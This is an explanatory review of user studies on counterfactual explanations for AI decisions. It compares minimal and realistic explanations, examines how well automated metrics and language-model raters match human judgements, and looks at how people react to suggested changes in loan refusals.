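In the online game Alien Zoo, each player feeds a pack of ten aliens for 12 rounds. In each round, the player chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model predicts a growth rate between 0 and 2 from this diet, and the game multiplies the pack's size by that rate. After every second round, the game shows the player's last two diets and, for each, a diet that would have worked better.

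Only three of the plants affect the growth rate. It depends on the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also contains one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players have to work this out from their results and the suggested diets.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 50 to each of two groups. Players in the closest group saw the closest diet that would have done better, while those in the realistic group saw the closest such diet that also appeared in the model's training data. After excluding anyone who rushed, failed attention checks or gave the same kind of answer throughout, the researchers had 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the realistic group.

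The closest group did better, contrary to the prediction. Its packs were larger by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the 12 rounds (p = .017), but the average difference over the whole game was not significant (p = .112).

The t values printed for the last two rounds are probably swapped. Kuhl and colleagues report t = 4.04 with p = .012 for round 11 and t = 2.53 with p < .001 for round 12, but both tests have the same degrees of freedom, so the larger t should have the smaller p. The effect sizes are a safer guide. The p-value of .012 matches a t of 2.53 with no correction for testing 12 rounds, so the lead in round 11 is weak evidence. The lead in round 12 would survive such a correction.

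The scoring system also makes small differences in diet look large, because each round multiplies the pack from the round before. A player whose diets always gave a growth rate of 1.2 would finish with about 89 aliens, compared with about 233 for a rate of 1.3. The closest group may therefore have fed its aliens only slightly better and started doing so long before round 11.

The groups hardly differed on the other measures. Both made decisions faster as the game went on. When the researchers asked afterwards which plants mattered, the closest group classified 2.85 of the five plants correctly on average and the realistic group 3.21, which is not a significant difference. The closest group rated the feedback's helpfulness at 3.70 on average and the realistic group at 3.64. The closest group had fed its aliens better but could not say more about why. Some players may just have copied the suggested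 diets into the next round, which would improve their results without requiring much understanding.

### Did the closest diets seem more plausible?

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players found the closest diets more plausible, since people tend to find an alternative more plausible the more it resembles the facts. But they did not ask players how plausible or similar the suggested diets seemed. The ratings they did collect don't support this idea, because players who found their feedback more plausible would probably also have found it more helpful. Kuhl and colleagues also mention that players who saw a very close alternative may have felt they had just missed a better result and tried harder, or that the larger changes may have been harder to take in.

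The closest diets may also have given players clearer information. Suppose a player feeds the aliens three leaves of every plant. Plant 2 then has no effect, because there is too much of plant 4 and too little of plant 5. One of the closest better diets removes a single leaf of plant 4, so the player can see what was wrong. If that diet is missing from the training data, a player in the realistic group might instead see one that removes a leaf of plant 4 and adds a leaf of plant 1. This diet works just as well, but the player can't tell that the extra leaf of plant 1 did nothing. If this explanation is right, people learn more from the first suggestion whether or not they find it plausible. But the closest group was no better at naming the plants that matter, which counts against this explanation.

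The experiment can't show which of these accounts is right because realism and distance varied together. Realistic suggestions can be further away than minimal ones but never closer. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic group saw larger changes, but do not report how much larger. If larger changes were less useful for any reason, this group would have been at a disadvantage even if realism itself was harmless or helpful.

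It is also doubtful that the supposedly realistic diets were realistic. To create the alien world, Kuhl and colleagues generated 100 copies of each of the 32,768 possible combinations of plants, then sampled 10,922 of these records to train the model. At least two thirds of the combinations were therefore missing from the training data, and only chance determined which. The missing diets were just as possible in this world as those present, whereas in real data a combination may be missing because it rarely or never occurs. The experiment shows what can happen when a method limits its suggestions to a sparse set of records, as some real methods do, but it is much weaker evidence about realism in any other sense.

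A smaller concern is that Kuhl and colleagues excluded 10 of the 50 players in the closest group and 16 of the 50 in the realistic group. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the gap was not due to chance, the realistic feedback may have led more people to give up and answer carelessly, and removing them would have made the realistic group look better than it was. The exclusions could also have biased the result the other way, so a replication should report results for everyone who took part.

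### Realistic houses

Players could not have recognized a realistic diet, because they knew nothing about aliens. In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) chose a subject people know something about. They trained a model on 44,957 German houses to predict which of eight price ranges a house belongs to. Their explanation method searches for an altered house that is close to the original and lies in a dense region of the data. They compared it with a version of Wachter and colleagues' method, which uses only distance.

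In one example, the original house dates from 1958, needs renovation and falls in the €200,000 to €350,000 range. The altered house falls in the €600,000 to €800,000 range. It is well kept and has 170 square metres of living space instead of 163, floor heating instead of central heating, and four parking spaces instead of two.

The researchers asked 46 students to each rate ten houses near where they studied. Some houses were real, and some came from one of the two explanation methods. Others were fakes, which the researchers made by drawing each feature at random from a different house. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3.

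| Source of the house | How realistic | How typical |
|---|---|---|
| Density-guided method | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Minimal method | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Real houses | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Fake houses | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The students rated the density-guided houses as significantly more realistic and more typical than the minimal ones, but the gap in realism was only 0.28 points, less than half the gap between real and fake houses. The reported effect size of 0.59 appears to be the probability that a density-guided house gets a higher rating than a minimal one, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The researchers estimated that the density around the altered house was typically more than 500 times as high with their method as with the minimal one, so a large improvement on the automated measure produced only a small improvement in people's ratings.

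The students had not seen the original houses when they gave these ratings, so they can't have been judging how much each house had changed. This avoids the problem in the Alien Zoo, where players saw both diets. But it also means the ratings show only whether people can recognize a realistic house, not whether they find it plausible that the original house could have been like that, or whether the comparison explains the price.

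In a second task, the students did see both houses and rated how well the differences between them explained the difference in price. The density-guided houses did better in 63% of pairs, although they changed a median of six features, compared with three for the minimal ones. The students noticed the extra changes and tended to think there were too many. Both results have p-values below 0.1 but apparently not below 0.05, so the evidence that people found the realistic explanations more suitable is weak.

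*User-centric explainable AI* (Förster, Hühn and colleagues, 2022), a later journal article, again reports that people found the group's explanations more realistic and typical than existing ones, and also more feasible. This supports the earlier ratings, but it comes from the same group testing its own method. Ratings of realism also can't show whether such explanations help people to scrutinize an AI system's decisions, which the earlier paper said should be tested.

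### Choosing between explanations

People may recognize that one explanation is more realistic and still prefer the other. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, had people on Mechanical Turk compare explanations from three methods. DiCE keeps changes small but does not require the result to be typical, FACE returns cases from the data, and the researchers' own method is a compromise. Each participant saw 12 pairs about one subject, chose the more satisfying explanation in each and wrote down why. The researchers expected people to like FACE most and DiCE least.

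The table shows the strongest preference that they report for each subject.

| Subject of the prediction | Number of choices | Strongest preference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 430 | Compromise over FACE | 0.062 |
| Lung cancer | 481 | DiCE over FACE | 0.014 |
| Income | 573 | FACE over DiCE | 0.084 |

The only significant preference was for DiCE over FACE, the reverse of the prediction. This is weak evidence, because comparing three pairs of methods on three subjects takes nine tests. If nobody had a real preference and the tests were independent, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The analysis also appears to treat all 1,484 choices as independent, although they came from only about 124 people making 12 choices each.

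In their written reasons, more people asked for extra changes than for fewer. For credit risk, people said they preferred an explanation because it had more detail in 28 choices, and because it had fewer changes in only two. For income, the figures were at least 40 and 8. Some participants thought that a small change could not justify a different prediction about someone's income. Williams and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals far from the original case because these seem to offer a more detailed plan. This conclusion is too strong, since people gave such reasons for only about 7% of the choices on these two subjects, and their choices did not consistently favour the method that makes the largest changes.

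The comments also show that people can find a recorded case implausible. One participant objected that a FACE explanation gave someone in technical support a doctorate. Another rejected one in which a person had yellow fingers but did not smoke. FACE had taken both cases from the data, so they met its criterion for realism, but they did not fit what these participants believed about jobs and smoking. Some people chose for reasons other than realism, such as one participant who preferred having yellow fingers to having anxiety.

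Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022), in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, found a much clearer preference. They compared Wachter and colleagues' method with CARE, which looks for cases that resemble the data, keeps related features consistent and obeys limits on what a person can change. Of 135 participants, 113 (84%) preferred CARE.

However, the methods differed in more than realism. CARE gave five suggestions for each person and the minimal method gave one. Every participant also saw CARE's suggestions first. Most importantly, the researchers had prevented CARE from changing anyone's race or gender or making anyone younger, but placed no such limits on the minimal method.

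This last difference probably explains why the ratings depended on the subject. About half the participants read explanations of whether a student would pass a course. For these, the minimal method often suggested that the student should be younger, and participants rated CARE significantly higher on every question, including whether the student could realistically act on the advice. The other participants read about people's incomes, where the minimal method often suggested that the person should be older. They did not find its suggestions significantly less realistic or less sensible than CARE's (p = 0.5 and 0.8), and the methods differed only on questions about the number and variety of suggestions. People may have disliked the advice because it was impossible, which a designer can prevent by allowing age only to increase, without requiring the altered case to be typical.

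### How people correct an image

In all these experiments, people responded to explanations a program had produced. Delaney and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to produce their own. They trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits and selected 50 images it had misclassified. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and told them, for example, that the program had mistaken a 5 for a 3. The students had to edit each image to help the program label it correctly. Half were free to edit as they liked, and the other half were told to make the smallest changes needed.

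The researchers gave the same images to four explanation methods. Three made significantly smaller changes than the students did. The fourth, REVISE, made changes about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the distance measure. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the three minimal methods.

The students' images were also better examples of the correct digit. The network's average confidence was 0.94 for their images, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the four methods. The students' images were also closer to typical examples of the digit on a measure based on how the network processes images. Other measures of realism agreed less well. On a pixel-based outlier measure, where higher means more typical, REVISE scored 0.32 and the students 0.06. Which explanations count as realistic can therefore depend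 on the measure.

In a pilot, five people corrected 30 doodles, with similar results. When the network mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the programs changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people make small changes to meaningful parts of an image rather than to its pixels. This would explain how an edit can seem small to the person who makes it but be large when a program measures it.

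But the task gave people good reasons to make large edits. As the researchers describe it, the drawing tool did not show whether an edit had changed the program's answer, so a student who did not know where the threshold lay had reason to go far past it. People also can't adjust hundreds of pixels by a tiny amount with a pen and an eraser. And each image had a correct label, so making it look more like a typical 5 removed the cause of the error, whereas a refused loan applicant has no correct answer to aim for.

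The researchers averaged all the students' edits of each image before comparing them with the programs' images. An average image can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so averaging may have made the students' changes look smaller than they were, but not larger. It may also have made the images look more typical, because individual quirks cancel out.

The paper also says that people prefer explanations that resemble typical cases, but the experiment did not test this. Participants did not choose between two explanations or try to learn from one. A person might draw a complete 5 to correct an image and still learn more about the network from seeing which few pixels caused its error.

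### Why the results differ

The table sets out the comparisons that asked people to respond to both kinds of explanation, or to the cases in them.

| Experiment | Subject | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhl and colleagues | Alien diets | Chose diets | Minimal better |
| Kuhl and colleagues | Alien diets | Rated the feedback | No significant difference |
| Förster and colleagues | Local houses | Rated realism without seeing the original | Realistic higher |
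| Förster and colleagues | Local houses | Rated how well the differences explained the price | Weak lead for realistic |
| Williams and colleagues | Credit, lung cancer, income | Chose the more satisfying explanation | No consistent preference |
| Spreitzer and colleagues | Passing a course | Rated the explanations | Realistic higher |
| Spreitzer and colleagues | Income | Rated the explanations | Mostly no significant difference |

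The sharpest conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Minimal explanations did better when people used them to make decisions, and realistic ones did better when people judged which cases looked realistic. The same people could show both results. Kuhl and colleagues also found different results for different measures, since their groups performed differently but gave similar ratings. In its review of earlier work, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reports only that people could not tell the two kinds of explanation apart. That describes the ratings but omits the difference in performance, which makes the earlier evidence look more favourable to realism than it is.

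The same review describes another experiment, in which realistic counterfactuals did not improve people's understanding of a system. Cai and colleagues asked 1,150 people to draw objects for a program to identify, then showed them real drawings by other people. When the program got an object wrong, seeing drawings of the same object improved people's understanding of the system, but seeing drawings of other objects, which served as counterfactuals, did not. Cai and colleagues did not compare these drawings with minimal changes.

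The outcome does not explain why the experiments that asked for judgements had different results. Familiarity might, because people need some knowledge of a subject to recognize what is realistic in it. The students knew something about local houses, but participants could not have known what aliens eat. However, most people also know something about incomes and credit, and participants had no clear preference for realistic explanations on these subjects, so familiarity is not enough to make people value realism.

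The size of the change has no consistent effect either. The altered houses with six changed features seemed no less suitable than those with three, which counts against the idea that people simply like small changes. The income data that Williams and colleagues used provide a stronger test. In a separate benchmark on these data, the average distance from the original case was 2.20 for FACE and 0.03 for DiCE, yet people leaned slightly towards FACE. Closeness does seem to matter somewhat. In a pilot with 20 people for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, a distance measure would have chosen the preferred explanation in 64% of cases.

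The size of the change may matter differently depending on the task. People trying to discover a rule benefit from seeing one change at a time, because any unnecessary change could mislead them. But a single change may not convince someone who is judging whether a house could really cost twice as much. This would explain both the advantage of minimal diets in the Alien Zoo and why some participants asked for more detail, but no experiment has yet varied both the task and the size of the change.

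### Separating realism from distance

Kuhl and colleagues called for larger studies to confirm their result. The later Alien Zoo experiment, described in AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI interview with Ulrike Kuhl* (2023), does not do this because it tested the direction of explanations rather than their realism. It compared players who learned how they could have done better, how they could have done worse, both or neither. Correlational studies of people's ratings, such as Domnich and colleagues' and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, can't separate realism from distance because they don't vary one while keeping the other fixed.

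A third group of players could separate the effect of realism from that of larger changes. These players would receive unrealistic diets that are as far from their own as the realistic ones and change the same number of plants. If they did as badly as the realistic group, the size of the changes would explain the result and realism would make no difference. If they did even worse, realism would be helping people, but not enough to make up for the extra distance. The alien world would also need regularities that players could learn, such as two plants that never grow in the same season, so that a diet could be unrealistic because it breaks one.

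## What people's ratings reward and what automated measures miss

Researchers who don't vary realism directly can still ask people to rate explanations on several qualities and see which ratings correlate with overall satisfaction. They can also check whether automated scores agree with those ratings. Both approaches measure what people approve of, which may differ from what helps them.

### Thirty explanations, eight questions

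*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterEval, a public dataset of people's ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations on eight qualities. The researchers recruited 206 people online, who took 42 minutes on average, and excluded 10 for careless answers.

The explanations are based on the output of existing methods, mostly for data about income and diabetes. In one, a 31-year-old at risk of diabetes is told to lower their glucose from 173 to 130 and raise their insulin from 160 to 181. The new insulin level would be above the normal range, which the questionnaire had just given as 16 to 166.

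The researchers altered some explanations so that the ratings would vary. Some suggested a different age or less education, and suggested pay rises ranged from €1,000 to €10,000. Others changed linked features, such as hours studied and average grade, in conflicting directions. Average satisfaction did vary, from 1.4 for the lowest-rated explanation to 5.2 for the highest-rated, on a scale from 1 to 6.

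The questionnaire defined feasible suggestions as "practical, realistic to implement and actionable". Trust meant believing that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome, and completeness meant that the explanation was enough to explain the outcome. People also rated consistency, understandability, fairness and complexity.

### What goes with satisfaction

Domnich and colleagues later used linear regression to predict each person's satisfaction with an explanation from their other seven ratings. Each quality's coefficient is the expected difference in satisfaction between two sets of ratings that differ by one point on that quality and match on the other six. The researchers then repeated the analysis without the feasibility and trust ratings.

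| Rated quality | Coefficient with all seven | Coefficient without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | |
| Feasibility | 0.36 | |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | −0.07 | −0.08 |

If someone rates one explanation 2 for feasibility and another 5, and rates both the same on everything else, the model predicts about 1.1 points more satisfaction with the second (3 × 0.36). All seven ratings together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction (R² = 0.757). Without feasibility and trust, this fell to 58% (R² = 0.580).

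This fall may be about 0.14 rather than 0.18. The margin of error for the second figure is ten times as large as for the first (0.081 against 0.008), which suggests that the researchers tested the two models differently. When they tested the full model on explanations it had not seen, R² was 0.721, with a margin of 0.070, and the 0.580 may come from a similar test.

Feasibility and trust resemble the likelihoods of the "if" and the "then" in Petrocelli and colleagues' measure of counterfactual potency. But potency is the product of the two likelihoods, while the regression adds the feasibility and trust ratings. Ratings of 1 and 6 have the same sum as ratings of 3 and 4, so the regression predicts about the same satisfaction for both pairs. Their products are 6 and 12, so people should be much less satisfied with the first pair if they judge explanations by something like potency.

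Domnich and colleagues did not test a product term, but they did try a decision tree, which can represent such combinations. The tree predicted new ratings of explanations used in training slightly better than linear regression did (R² of 0.755 against 0.737), but it did much worse on new explanations (0.549 against 0.721). The data therefore don't show whether a convincing "then" part of an explanation can make up for an impossible "if" part.

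### Why the coefficients do not show causes

The result seems to favour realistic explanations, but the feasibility question combined several meanings of "realistic". A participant could call it realistic for our applicant to give up the car, which is possible but unusual, or to earn 60,000 and owe 30,000, which is common but out of reach within a year. The explanations also mixed these meanings, because the researchers varied feasibility by making changes larger, moving values outside the range of the data and altering features that nobody can change.

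The satisfaction question also overlapped with the feasibility and trust questions. The questionnaire defined a satisfactory scenario as one that effectively explains how to reach a different outcome. A suggestion that nobody can carry out, or that wouldn't work, doesn't meet that definition. The question's wording may therefore explain part of the link between satisfaction and its two strongest predictors, feasibility and trust. Feasibility might have mattered less if the researchers had asked how well the explanation showed why the model made its decision.

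The seven qualities also overlap. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many ratings, feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness all belonged largely to the same dimension. People seem to form one general opinion of an explanation and apply it to most of the questions. When the researchers removed feasibility and trust, the coefficient for consistency rose from 0.07 to 0.32, because consistency overlaps with those two ratings and took on some of their predictive power.

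The small coefficient for fairness (0.02) is misleading, because every explanation that people rated as unfair also got a low satisfaction rating. A suggestion to be a different gender is both unfair and infeasible, so the regression can attribute the low satisfaction to either. People who judge such an explanation as advice will rate it poorly even if it would help someone contest the decision.

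The order of the questions may have strengthened the correlations further. Participants always rated satisfaction first and feasibility second, so some may have kept their second answer in line with their first. People who gave high ratings on every question would also have raised the correlations.

The coefficients for complexity and understandability are hard to interpret for other reasons. The complexity scale ran from "too simple" to "too complex", with the ideal in the middle, and satisfaction was lower at both ends. A straight line can't represent that pattern, so complexity may matter more than its small coefficient suggests. The researchers had worded every explanation as clearly as they could, which left little variation in understandability for the regression to use.

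To separate these influences, an experiment would have to vary them independently. For instance, researchers could describe the same debt repayment as easy or hard for the applicant, and as certain or unlikely to secure the loan. CounterEval doesn't vary them this way. It is good evidence that people dislike explanations that seem impossible or ineffective, but it can't show how much they care about either quality alone, or whether they care about data plausibility at all.

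### Seven automated measures

Most developers rely on scores that a program can compute instead of collecting ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tests seven of these scores against people's judgements. The researchers selected 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and 167 people each rated 12 of them. Participants said whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into a quality score.

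| Measure | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of features changed |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the altered case to its five nearest real cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | How strongly two separately trained models agree that the altered case belongs to the desired class |
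| Trust score | How far the altered case is from the nearest other class, divided by how far it is from its own |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's five main features belongs to the features changed |

Lower scores are supposed to be better on the first three measures, and higher scores on the others. Some names are misleading. Completeness here has little to do with the completeness people rated in CounterEval, and the trust score does not measure anyone's trust.

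The trust score uses the average distance to the three nearest cases in each class. Suppose the lender's file contains the three approved applicants from the earlier example and three refused ones, including ours. If our applicant's income rises to 45,000, the altered case is on average 3,667 from the refused applicants and 12,667 from the approved ones, which gives a trust score of 0.29. At an income of 50,000, the distances are 8,000 and 11,000, and the score is 0.73. The measure gives higher scores to cases well inside the approved group than to minimal ones near the threshold.

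Across all 85 explanations, the trust score was the only measure that correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.31, p = 0.004). That correlation would remain significant after correcting for testing seven measures, but the trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

Some of these near-zero correlations were stronger within individual datasets. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). In the obesity dataset, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). No correlation was significant in the heart disease dataset. Because diversity correlated negatively with ratings in one dataset and positively in another, a designer who relied on the combined figure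 would miss both relationships.

### Which way the ratings run

It is unclear what the signs of these correlations mean. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number is a good rating, but the researchers interpret the correlations as if a high number were good. For example, they take the negative correlations for mushrooms to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. That is correct only if they reversed the scale first, and they don't mention doing so when they describe how they combined the ratings.

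The average ratings do not look reversed. Understandability has the lowest average, at 1.87, and the other four are between 2.12 and 2.20. If low numbers are good, people rated the explanations better for understandability than for satisfaction, as in CounterEval. If low numbers were bad, 1.87 would mean that people mostly found the explanations hard to understand and rated understandability the worst of the five.

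An earlier study by the same group suggests the same thing. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people the same five questions, on the same scale, about credit decisions. About 75% found the counterfactuals understandable, but only about 40% found them detailed enough.

If the correlations use the same numbers as the averages, they mean the opposite of what was published. People would have preferred more and larger changes to the mushrooms, and would have given worse ratings to explanations with a high trust score. The 2024 results are compatible with a preference for more and larger changes. Only about 35% of participants thought explanations with one feature had enough detail, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. But these figures combine counterfactuals with other types of explanation,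 so they are only indirect evidence.

The reversed reading would also mean, oddly, that people were less satisfied with obesity explanations that changed the features that mattered most to the model. The researchers may have reversed the ratings for the correlations but not for the table of averages. Until someone checks this against the data, we can't use the correlation of 0.31 as evidence for or against a preference for realistic cases. The conclusion that the measures behave differently in different datasets holds either way, because reversing the scale would flip every sign.

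### Worse than guessing the average

The researchers also tested whether the measures could predict ratings in combination. They trained several kinds of model on four fifths of the explanations in a dataset, predicted the ratings of the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every explanation. They scored the predictions with:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

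R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that. Suppose three explanations have ratings of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Guessing the average, 2.0, each time gives a total squared error of 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08. A model that predicts 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 has a total squared error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.18, so its R² is 1 − 0.18/0.08 = −1.25.

That is almost exactly the average for linear regression in the study (−1.253). Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best, with an average score of −0.474. They did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where 95 of the 127 possible combinations of measures gave a positive R². The best combination, which used three measures, reached 0.33, though the highest of 127 results will be partly luck.

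These scores show that the models failed to generalize, but the measures may still contain information about people's ratings. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, so a model with up to seven measures had to learn from about 20 to 24. With so few examples, a model can easily fit chance patterns that don't hold for new explanations.

The same problem affects the correlations within each dataset. The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. For a true correlation of 0.3, the chance is only about a third. They argue that a measure with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use. That argument is reasonable if the measure is meant to replace human raters, but a weaker correlation could still show that people care about realism.

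The explanations may also have been too similar, since they all came from a single prototype method that already favours typical cases. People's ratings varied little, either because of this similarity or because the differences were hard to notice. The standard deviation of average satisfaction was 0.28 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.11 on a six-point scale in CounterEval. If the explanations differed little in realism, realism would hardly predict ratings in this study, even if it matters in general. The study also can't show how people would have rated clearly unrealistic cases.

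Comparing these results with CounterEval, where ratings of other qualities predicted satisfaction well, exaggerates the weakness of automated measures. In CounterEval, the same people rated satisfaction and the other qualities in the same sitting, and the explanations varied much more.

Even so, the seven measures leave out much of what CounterEval's participants seemed to care about. None of them accounts for whether a person could make the suggested change. Proximity, for example, gives the same score to becoming five years older and becoming five years younger. The 2026 study didn't ask about feasibility, and its mushroom examples didn't suggest changes anyone could make, so it can't show whether adding actionability would improve the predictions. Feasibility might also help explain why players rated both kinds of feedback about equally in the Alien Zoo, where all the suggested diets were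 equally easy to choose.

A distance measure can include some of this if it reflects what a particular person finds hard to change. In the pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, people preferred the explanation ranked best by a sparsity measure in 70% of cases, slightly more often than they preferred the one ranked best by proximity. The researchers then used the choices of 41 other people to estimate how hard each person found it to change each feature. A model that combined these personal weights with a judgement of whether the changes were acceptable predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. The two studies used different participants and tasks, so the improvement may not be exactly that large.

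### Language models in place of people

Because ratings are expensive to collect and automated measures predict them poorly, some researchers have asked language models to do the rating. Domnich and colleagues tested this on CounterEval by reducing each average rating to low, medium or high and asking models to predict the category. Without any training on the ratings, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

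The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, on 80% of the ratings. It reached 85% accuracy when the training data included ratings of the same explanations on other qualities, which is an easy test because the qualities overlap so much. Its accuracy was 81% on six explanations that were not in the training data. The table shows its accuracy for four of the qualities.

| Quality | Familiar explanations, after training | New explanations, before training | New explanations, after training |
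|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 96% | 50% | 88% |
| Completeness | 83% | 33% | 75% |
| Feasibility | 96% | 54% | 67% |
| Trust | 67% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model was least accurate on trust and feasibility for new explanations, and these are the two qualities most closely linked to satisfaction. Each figure in the last two columns is based on only six explanations, so the exact percentages mean little. But the drop for feasibility, from 96% to 67%, suggests that the model had partly learned which explanations people disliked rather than how to recognize an unrealistic suggestion.

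Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used language models to repeat a whole experiment. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, they gave seven models the tasks from an earlier study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the earlier study's conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it could see its previous answers.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 more recent models on adapted versions of five human studies. They compared how the models and the original participants ranked explanations, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

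This agreement is weaker than it sounds. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, so swapping two neighbours still gives a correlation of 0.5, and half of all random rankings score at least that. In a fourth study, about changes that could reverse a loan refusal, the score measured only whether the models' stated willingness to make a change fell as the change got larger, as the original participants' had. A model that only followed a distance measure would therefore have got a perfect score.

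None of the five studies compared realistic counterfactuals with minimal ones, and this comparison would be especially difficult for a language model. Kenny and colleagues point out that a model's average ratings can be wrong and still give the right ranking if its errors are similar for both explanations. The ranking stays correct as long as the errors differ by less than people's average ratings do. In Förster and colleagues' study, people rated the density-guided houses only 0.28 points more realistic than the minimal ones. A language model that overrated the minimal houses by 0.1 and underrated the density-guided ones by 0.2 would put them in the wrong order.

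Collecting more responses from the model would not correct this kind of error. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses were usually enough to give a stable ranking, but they judged stability by comparison with the model's ranking from the full data, not with people's. They recommend language models mainly for comparing very different types of explanation, and as a supplement to human studies.

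Language models can also get the size of an effect wrong. In an experiment on how accurate people think political headlines are, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of the human results while others exaggerated or distorted their size. A designer needs to know the size as well as the direction to decide whether a small gain in perceived realism justifies a larger change.

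People and language models may also prefer different explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that people preferred explanations that could not have been accurate about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked, while language models preferred explanations based only on the user's history. Both tended to rate longer explanations higher (correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for the models). People also disagreed with one another much more than the models did, so model ratings can make readers' opinions of an explanation look far more uniform than they are.

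## Whether people accept and act on the changes suggested

Methods that search for the smallest change are often based on the assumption that people are more likely to accept and carry out a small change than a large one. Ratings of explanations given to other people don't test this, because a person can approve of advice to a stranger that they wouldn't follow themselves. In a few experiments, researchers have asked people how they would respond if their own application were refused, or have observed them planning a second application.

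### Advice that people can follow

Kirfel and Liefgreen argued in a 2021 workshop paper, *What If (and How …)?*, that actionability shapes how people perceive counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, tested whether actionability also makes people react better to a refusal. They asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had rejected their application for a home loan, and showed them a letter from each bank.

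One letter gave no reason. Two gave a reason, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The other two said the applicant would have a better chance in future with a 10% higher income or a 10% smaller loan. The table shows average ratings out of 5, estimated from the researchers' statistical models.

| What the letter said | Actionable | Fair | Attractive bank |
|---|---|---|---|
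| No reason | 1.71 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Income or balance too low | 3.12 | 2.97 | 2.72 |
| Increase your income by 10% | 3.55 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| Ask for 10% less | 3.94 | 3.37 | 3.00 |

People reacted better to a letter with a reason than to one without, and better still to a letter with advice. Langer and Valera expected the advice to request a smaller loan to get the best reactions, because asking for less is easier than earning more. Participants found it more actionable, but it made the bank significantly less attractive (p = 0.01), and the difference in fairness was not significant (p = 0.06). The researchers suggest that participants imagined needing the full amount. A change can be easy to make because the person gives up part of what they wanted, as when our loan applicant clears the debt by returning the car.

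The benefit of advice may not come from actionability alone. Langer and Valera point out that the letters with advice also contained more information about how the system worked. Those letters were also more encouraging, because only they mentioned a higher chance of approval.

### Five plans for a refused car loan

In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) directly tested whether people prefer smaller changes. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no other loans. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and gave 16 details about themselves, such as education, job, working hours and use of Facebook.

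Two weeks later, the researchers told all the participants that an AI system had rejected their application, and showed each of them five plans for getting approval. Each plan showed the participant's profile beside an "ideal" one and highlighted the differences. Participants were therefore judging changes to their own lives, unlike Kirfel and Liefgreen's participants.

Each ideal profile belonged to a real person. The researchers had surveyed 4,057 workers, 3,683 of whom disclosed their income. For each participant, they picked one of the profiles with the fewest differences, one of those with the smallest total difference, and three others at random. They ruled out changes that are impossible or extremely rare, such as losing a degree.

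To calculate the total difference, they divided each change on a numerical scale by the range of that scale and added the results. For example, one plan promoted an employee to section chief, a change of three out of nine steps (0.33), and reduced daily working hours by one out of six steps (0.17). This plan changed two features and had a total difference of 0.5.

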